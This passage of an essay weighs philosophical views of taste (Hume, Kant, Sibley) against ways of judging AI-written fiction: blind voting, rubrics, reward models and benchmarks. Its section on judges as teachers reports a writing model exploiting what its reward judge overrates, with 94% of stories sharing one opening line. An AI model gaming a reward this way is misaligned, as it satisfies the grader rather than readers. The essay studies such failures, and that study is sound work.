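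It is unclear whether popularity's influence on a verdict should be discounted. A teenager may enjoy a song more because her friends love it, and that enjoyment is real, so someone choosing music for a party should take it into account. But her vote then reflects her friends' opinions as well as the song, and a developer who counts it alongside theirs as an independent judgment will count their opinions twice.

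People may like a familiar work more because repetition biases them or because they have come to understand it better. Hume wanted critics to go over a work several times, and a listener who learns to hear the four voices in a fugue has surely gained something. A developer could distinguish the two effects by showing some readers a story several times and then testing whether they notice more than new readers do, for example by changing a detail that matters to the ending. If they like the story more but don't notice more, mere exposure is the more likely explanation.

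The positions differ most on authorship. A follower of Hume would count hostility towards machines as a prejudice, like enmity towards a human author, and would ask critics to set it aside. But on Walton's view, facts about a work's origin help determine its category, so a critic who doesn't know them may misperceive the work. Theories that appeal to fully informed judges also seem to require that the judges know who wrote the text. A relativist can say that authorship matters by some readers' standards and not by others'.

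Kant discusses a similar case, in which an innkeeper hides a boy in the bushes to imitate a nightingale for his guests. They are enchanted, but once they learn of the trick, none of them can bear to listen for long. Kant explains that they had been interested in the song as a product of nature, and he doesn't suggest that they had misheard it.

A woman who learns that a chatbot wrote her husband's love letter has good reason to value it less, but no reason to think its sentences are clumsier. Similarly, a reader who calls the imagery in an ending muddled should call it muddled whoever wrote it. A developer could therefore ask separately how well a text is written and how much the reader values having it, and expect authorship to affect mainly the second answer.

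Even people who think authorship matters shouldn't trust the Czech ratings as they stand. Readers guessed authorship wrong more often than right, so if their beliefs about authorship did lower the ratings, those beliefs were mostly false.

### What blind, randomized voting can fix

A developer can prevent some of these influences by hiding information and shuffling the order:

| Influence | Precaution | What remains |
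|---|---|---|
| Other people's votes | Hide the counts | The general reputation of a style |
| Order of reading | Randomize it | An effect on each single vote |
| The author's name | Hide it | Readers' guesses |
| Familiarity | None | All of it |
| Length and formatting | None | All of it, as in Arena's votes |

Randomizing the reading order cancels the order's effect on the total vote but doesn't make any one voter more reliable. Suppose 60% of readers choose the plain ending when they read it first and 50% when they read it second. If half read it first, it gets 55% overall, and neither ending benefits from the order. But at least one reader in ten would have voted differently if the order had been reversed. A system that learns each reader's taste should therefore show her some pairs again in reverse order.

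Readers' guesses about authorship are harder to correct for. A developer might ask each voter which ending she thinks a machine wrote, then adjust for her answer. But if she chose the ornate one because she disliked it, the adjustment would remove part of her real verdict. It would be better to run a separate experiment that assigns the labels at random. If the plain ending gets 61% of the votes when readers are told that a person wrote it and a machine wrote the other, and 49% when the labels are swapped, belief about authorship shifts the vote by about 12 points.

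A language model wrote both endings, so a simpler precaution is also available to the developer, who can tell readers this before they vote. Neither ending can then gain from a false belief that a person wrote it. Readers may enjoy both endings less, but they can still say which they prefer.

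## Whether good taste can be written down as rules

A developer could write down what makes an ending good and have software check for it, instead of collecting more votes. The list would stay the same regardless of the order of the endings or who wrote them. Kant denied that rules could settle whether a poem is beautiful. Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) set out more precisely what such a list can't do.

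### Why no description makes a vase delicate

Sibley compares "delicate" with "intelligent". Someone may be intelligent because she follows complicated instructions, masters facts quickly and solves chess problems. None of these abilities is enough alone, but if she has enough of them, nobody can reasonably deny that she is intelligent. Each ability also counts only in favor of calling her intelligent, since being good at chess is never a reason to call someone unintelligent.

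"Delicate" doesn't work like this. A vase can be pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled without being delicate. However many such features a description adds, someone who hasn't seen the vase never has to agree that it is delicate. Pale colours and slim lines are as typical of insipid things as of delicate ones. Similarly, a regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous.

Rules can still exclude some descriptions. If a painting consists only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn background, it can't be garish. Sibley claims that features anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can point out never guarantee that an aesthetic term applies. The plain ending may be restrained because it has short sentences and no comparisons, but the washing-machine manual has both features and isn't restrained.

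Sibley can accept that two identical endings must be equally graceful. He denies only that anyone can draw a general rule from the graceful endings and use it to decide whether the next one is graceful.

### The case for rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a work. To train a model with one, a developer has a program or a language model score each output on every criterion and uses the weighted total as the reward, in place of a reward model's score.

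Rubrics take little time and computation to write. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models write and repeatedly revise an eight-criterion rubric for jokes, which took 492 model calls and four minutes. Anyone can also read a rubric and see whether it gives points for length, whereas Arena's researchers needed a statistical analysis to find out how strongly its votes favoured long answers. And people can argue about a rubric before training starts. For example, a novelist who thinks the criterion "delivers an emotional payoff" would ruin quiet stories can ask the developer to remove it.

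Even if Sibley is right, rubrics are still important for catching faults. A line that penalizes contradictory comparisons would have caught the muddled sea imagery without having to define good imagery.

His argument also allows rubrics to use aesthetic terms. According to *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later defence of his thesis, such terms can often help define one another, although no plain description is enough to establish that one applies. For example, a drawing may be graceful because its lines flow smoothly. But a developer who writes a criterion such as "the rhythm holds when read aloud" still needs a grader with the taste to hear when it does.

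### How much of people's preferences the criteria capture

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure what such lists leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged, rather than asking for new ratings. The texts include Reddit stories, jokes, academic papers and answers to mathematics questions. They count 317 million human judgments of these texts, but only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are mostly totals, such as the number of likes.

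For each of 42 tasks, such as guessing which stories got more votes, they compared three predictors:

- The first used only programs, which checked things like how a story's paragraphs were arranged or whether a piece of code passed its tests.
- The second added written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning". A language model read each text and scored it on every criterion.
- The third was a language model trained on the texts themselves and what had happened to them. It could also use the criterion scores.

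All three learned from past outcomes how to weight their inputs, but only the third could find patterns that nobody had written down.

The researchers compared the predictors by AUC (area under the curve). Suppose someone picks one story at random from those with many votes and another from those with few. The AUC is the chance that the predictor gives the first story the higher score, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. Because guessing already earns 0.5, they subtract it before comparing:

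$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC of criteria} - 0.5}{\text{AUC of full model} - 0.5}$$

For votes on stories in the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each score gives an articulated share of 0.165/0.292, or about 57%. This share covers only what the full model could predict, not everything that readers liked. A better full model would lower it even if the criteria stayed the same.

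The share was at least 85% in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. It was about 85% for Reddit jokes, which the researchers hadn't expected. But the best single criterion for jokes was "virality/shareability", for which the grader guesses whether a joke will be popular. Such a criterion can predict votes very well without explaining what makes a joke funny.

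The programs are the closest thing in this study to Sibley's plain features. Depending on the field, they captured between 13% and 80% of what the full model could predict. Even in mathematics, checks for correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept (an AUC of at most 0.55), while written criteria such as a "brief, inevitable, clear argument" reached about 0.65. Sibley could accept all these results, because he allowed that some features typically go with a quality and denied only that they guarantee it.

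### How firm the 57% is

A full model can also predict votes from features unrelated to quality. For example, if horror prompts drew both more first-person stories and more votes, the model might score stories higher for using the word "I". Spangher and colleagues searched for such spurious features by scrambling the words of a text, comparing only texts of the same length or period, and asking a language model whether a feature concerned quality. As they corrected for up to 70 of these features, the full model's AUC on the stories fell from 0.79 towards 0.73.

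The criteria may also have been incomplete. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 0.668 with more criteria from their own search. But when they added criteria found by three other published methods, it rose to 0.703. Allowing for criteria still undiscovered, they estimated a ceiling of 0.712.

| Story votes | Criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
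|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Criteria at their estimated ceiling | 0.712 | 0.792 | 73% |
| Full model corrected for spurious features | 0.665 | 0.73 | 72% |

Making both changes would raise the share to 92%. That is probably too high, because the correction should lower the criteria's score too, and some of the criteria may have picked up the same spurious features. Spangher and colleagues put the unstated part at 34% to 43% for this task. But the rise from 0.665 to 0.703 shows that when a search stops finding useful criteria, the limit may be the search method rather than what people can put into words. Averaged over thirteen tasks, the unstated part was 38% with the researchers' own criteria and 21% at the estimated ceiling.

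Like Arena's correction for length, this one needs a judgment of taste. The researchers acknowledge that statistics can't show whether a feature is spurious, because someone has to argue that it isn't part of quality.

### Experts' choices are easier to put into words

Spangher and colleagues found that the articulated share was highest for expert selections, such as prizes and best-of lists, and lowest for crowd votes. One might have expected the reverse, with crowds following simple rules and experts relying on a feel for the work that they can't explain. For academic papers, the share was 64% for prizes, 61% for conference acceptance and 58% for later citations. The contrast was much greater in fiction, where the criteria predicted expert best-of lists as well as the full model did.

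The unstated part of a decision tended to be larger when more people were involved (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). The researchers connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group shares and keeps revising, so nobody manages to write it down.

There are simpler explanations. Editors and prize juries often have to justify their choices to one another, which favours qualities they can name. The trained readers who compared human and AI prose could also say much more than other readers about why they preferred a passage. And crowd votes depend on things other than the text, such as when someone posted a story, and the full model may have partly picked up these influences despite the corrections.

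The amount of data may also partly explain the fiction result. One expert list, the Wigleaf Top 50 for very short fiction, supplied only 1,568 stories, all already longlisted, whereas the researchers had 96,080 stories with votes. A full model has less chance to learn unstated patterns from a small set of similar stories. However, the researchers found that harder-to-predict tasks didn't generally have a larger or smaller articulated share.

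If the result holds, it should encourage followers of Hume, because the joint verdict of good critics might be easier to write down than the preferences of a crowd. However, these experts were working editors and juries, and nobody had tested them for Hume's five qualities.

### What selecting by criteria leaves out

The part of preference that the criteria miss matters only if it changes which texts rank first. Spangher and colleagues looked at groups of human-written texts from which people had picked a favourite, such as several stories written for the same prompt. The full model ranked the readers' favourite first about 6 percentage points more often than the criteria did (95% confidence interval 1 to 11). For papers and their citations, the difference was 17 points.

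Three language models then wrote 18 stories for each prompt, and both predictors ranked these along with some human stories. On average, the full model's top-ranked story was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, but the criteria's top-ranked story was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. A developer who kept the stories with the best criterion scores would therefore tend to lose some of what the full model had learned from readers.

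For one prompt, about a necromancer, the piece that ranked highest on the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. It got full marks for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The piece the full model ranked highest was a first-person account with the opposite scores.

Nobody voted on these generated stories, so the comparison can't show which of the two was better. Part of the asymmetry is unsurprising, because the full model received the criterion scores but the criteria predictor didn't receive the text. The researchers only ranked finished stories and didn't use either predictor as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model would adjust its writing to raise the score. It's therefore still unknown how far such training would move the writing away from readers' preferences.

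The necromancer example is also odd evidence for something that can't be put into words, since the list already included two criteria about voice. The researchers describe the full model as favouring rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice, all of which could go into a rubric. The difficulty here seems to be recognizing these qualities and deciding how much they should count.

### How well graders do on close pairs

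Other researchers have tested graders on pairs of texts. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres. The researchers removed texts with bad grammar, factual errors or ignored instructions, and tried to match the two texts in each pair for length. Eleven trained annotators judged the pairs, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of its three annotators agreed which text was better.

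Standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the better text 52.7% of the time. Language models asked to choose between the texts did so 53.9% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, so both kinds of model had apparently learned to recognize errors much better than style. The English results printed for two of the four standard models are identical in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake, but leaving one of them out raises the average only to 53.5% and doesn't change the conclusion.

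One reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing did far better, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. *Beyond Correctness* attributes this to the reasoning. But two similar models got only 57% and 62% in English, and general chatbots with built-in reasoning did no better than those without it, so something else about the successful model must have helped. Its score still shows these judgments were largely predictable. But the annotators had trained for eight hours with a written rubric, so they may have been applying standards that are easier than usual to state.

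The results look better when the labels come from Reddit votes. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters on 73% of the test pairs, and reward models trained on the training pairs agreed on 78%. Fein and colleagues also ran an online study with newly generated stories, in which the trained models' rankings again matched people's preferences more closely.

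The two benchmarks are consistent, because a grader can learn what one forum rewards from tens of thousands of its votes and still fail on carefully matched pairs that other people have judged. All these graders are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### When experts write down their own criteria

If the grader's problem were not knowing an expert's standards, telling it the standards should help. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The experts described their backgrounds and the criteria they used. The researchers then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, first using only the expert's background and then adding the criteria.

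Adding the criteria made the model match seven of the nine experts less often. Its match rate stayed the same for one expert and rose for the other. In the worst case, the share of scores it got exactly right fell from 32% to 18%.

One interpretation is that experts don't know what they respond to. But they wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may have invented tidy reasons for their scores. The researchers also tried only one fairly small model, and they trained it with a technique designed for changing single facts, which may be a poor way to teach a set of standards. The study also used business proposals rather than works of art, though innovativeness was the hardest quality to match.

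The experts weren't entirely consistent. When they rescored some proposals three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest differed by one point. Even a model that had learned an expert's standards perfectly would often have missed her exact score.

### An accurate judge can be a poor teacher

Developers use graders to train writing models as well as to rank existing stories. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether graders that are better at judging stories are also better for training.

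They first trained a large model on LitBench's story pairs until it agreed with the voters 79% of the time, and used it as the reference model. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its verdicts, some giving only an answer and others reasoning first. Finally, they used each judge to train a writing model by having the judge repeatedly choose between two of the model's new stories, and the reference model rated the results.

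The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on existing human stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating. Even among reasoning judges, one that was 79.2% accurate trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

A likely explanation is that a judge's accuracy on human stories is a poor guide to its accuracy on the stories a writer produces during training. Training rewards the writer for whatever the judge overrates, including things human authors rarely do. A judge that makes fewer mistakes can therefore do more harm if its mistakes are easier to exploit. Raychev and colleagues didn't establish that this was the cause. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was harmful.

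The ratings are also open to doubt because the reference was a model trained on votes. When a different model compared some of the best stories, the answer-only side won only 42 of 80 comparisons. No people judged the results.

In one setting, 94% of the stories the answer-only writer produced at its peak had the same opening line, and the reference model still rated that writer highly. A grader that sees only one or two stories at a time can't detect the repetition, and a rubric that describes a single good story doesn't help it do so.

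### A rule that was there and didn't help

Surge AI, which criticized Arena's voters, has also criticized automated graders. It had professional writers make more than 5,000 blind comparisons for its own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench. It then checked EQ-Bench, a popular creative-writing leaderboard where a version of Claude grades the stories, and reported that the grader agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. Surge again has a commercial interest in the finding, and "as little as" suggests that 43% is the worst result, not the average.

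In one of its examples, someone asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One model's story had four metaphors in its first five sentences. The human judges all preferred the other story, but EQ-Bench's grader strongly favoured the overwritten one for originality, writing quality and coherence.

The grader's rubric included "Avoids Poetic Overload", and the grader correctly scored the simpler story higher on that criterion. The overwritten story still won because it scored higher on almost everything else. A human reader who finds a story overloaded will usually also find it less coherent and less well written, but the grader scored those qualities as if the overload hardly affected them. This is an example of Sibley's problem, because the same metaphor can improve one story and spoil another that already has too many.

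### Passing a test of taste without taste

Developers can check their graders by comparing them with experts, but Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*. For a pilot of their benchmark, TasteBench, three human experts compared 250 pairs of images, brand designs, book items and technical designs. A program that always picked the first item would have scored 95.6%, because the people who assembled the pairs had usually put the better one first. One that looked for a telltale word in the file names would have scored 91.2%.

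Shuffling the items and renaming the files fixes both problems but leaves a third, that most of the choices were probably as easy as Milton against Ogilby. The experts had been unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs. With the order shuffled, all five AI models tested scored 100% on everything except the images, where they scored between 84% and 91%. A perfect score on such easy pairs can't show whether a model could judge the two endings. Wu and colleagues accept this and call for harder pairs.

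Even without tricks, a rubric can give a strange result. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a single model judge to score AI-made designs and award-winning human ones on five qualities. One image generator, ArtArk, had a higher average than the prize winners, though the benchmark's code is in an online repository under ArtArk's name, which is a reason for caution. All six generators scored below the winners on originality, the quality with the largest weight, but ArtArk's other scores more than made up for it. Those weights were a choice, and a jury that cared even more about originality could have ranked the winners above ArtArk.

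### Whether the rules or the graders are at fault

These failures might happen because the criteria leave out something that matters, or because the graders are bad at applying them. Most of the evidence can't distinguish between these causes, because language models did the grading in nearly every experiment.

Spangher and colleagues tried to rule out bad grading. They estimated that ideal wording of the criteria would raise the AUC by at most 0.05 and an ideal language model judge by at most 0.03, which isn't enough to close the gap for stories. But they based these estimates on the performance of existing models, and no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study.

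They also had two people look at texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did. Many of the texts were clearly written, had a twist or contained a new idea. These qualities aren't hard to name, but novelty may be hard to grade because a grader reading one story doesn't know what else the forum's readers have seen. The full model had trained on thousands of the forum's stories. A criterion such as "uses an idea this forum hasn't seen before" is easy to write, but a grader would need access to the other stories to apply it.

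Current lists of rules capture much of what people prefer, often more than half of what a model can learn from the texts, but they usually miss something. The experiments don't show that a better list would miss it too. The evidence against relying on current graders is stronger. Several did little better than guessing on close pairs, and a grader's accuracy on old stories poorly predicted how well it would train a writer.

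A developer could separate the two causes by having experienced writers score a few hundred stories on the twenty most useful criteria. If their scores predicted readers' choices as well as the full model did, the list would be adequate and the developer would need better graders. If their scores did no better than a language model's, the list would be missing something, and the developer would have to keep collecting people's choices. Neither result would refute Sibley's claim. Even if the list succeeded, it would do so because the writers used their taste to hear whether the rhythm held.
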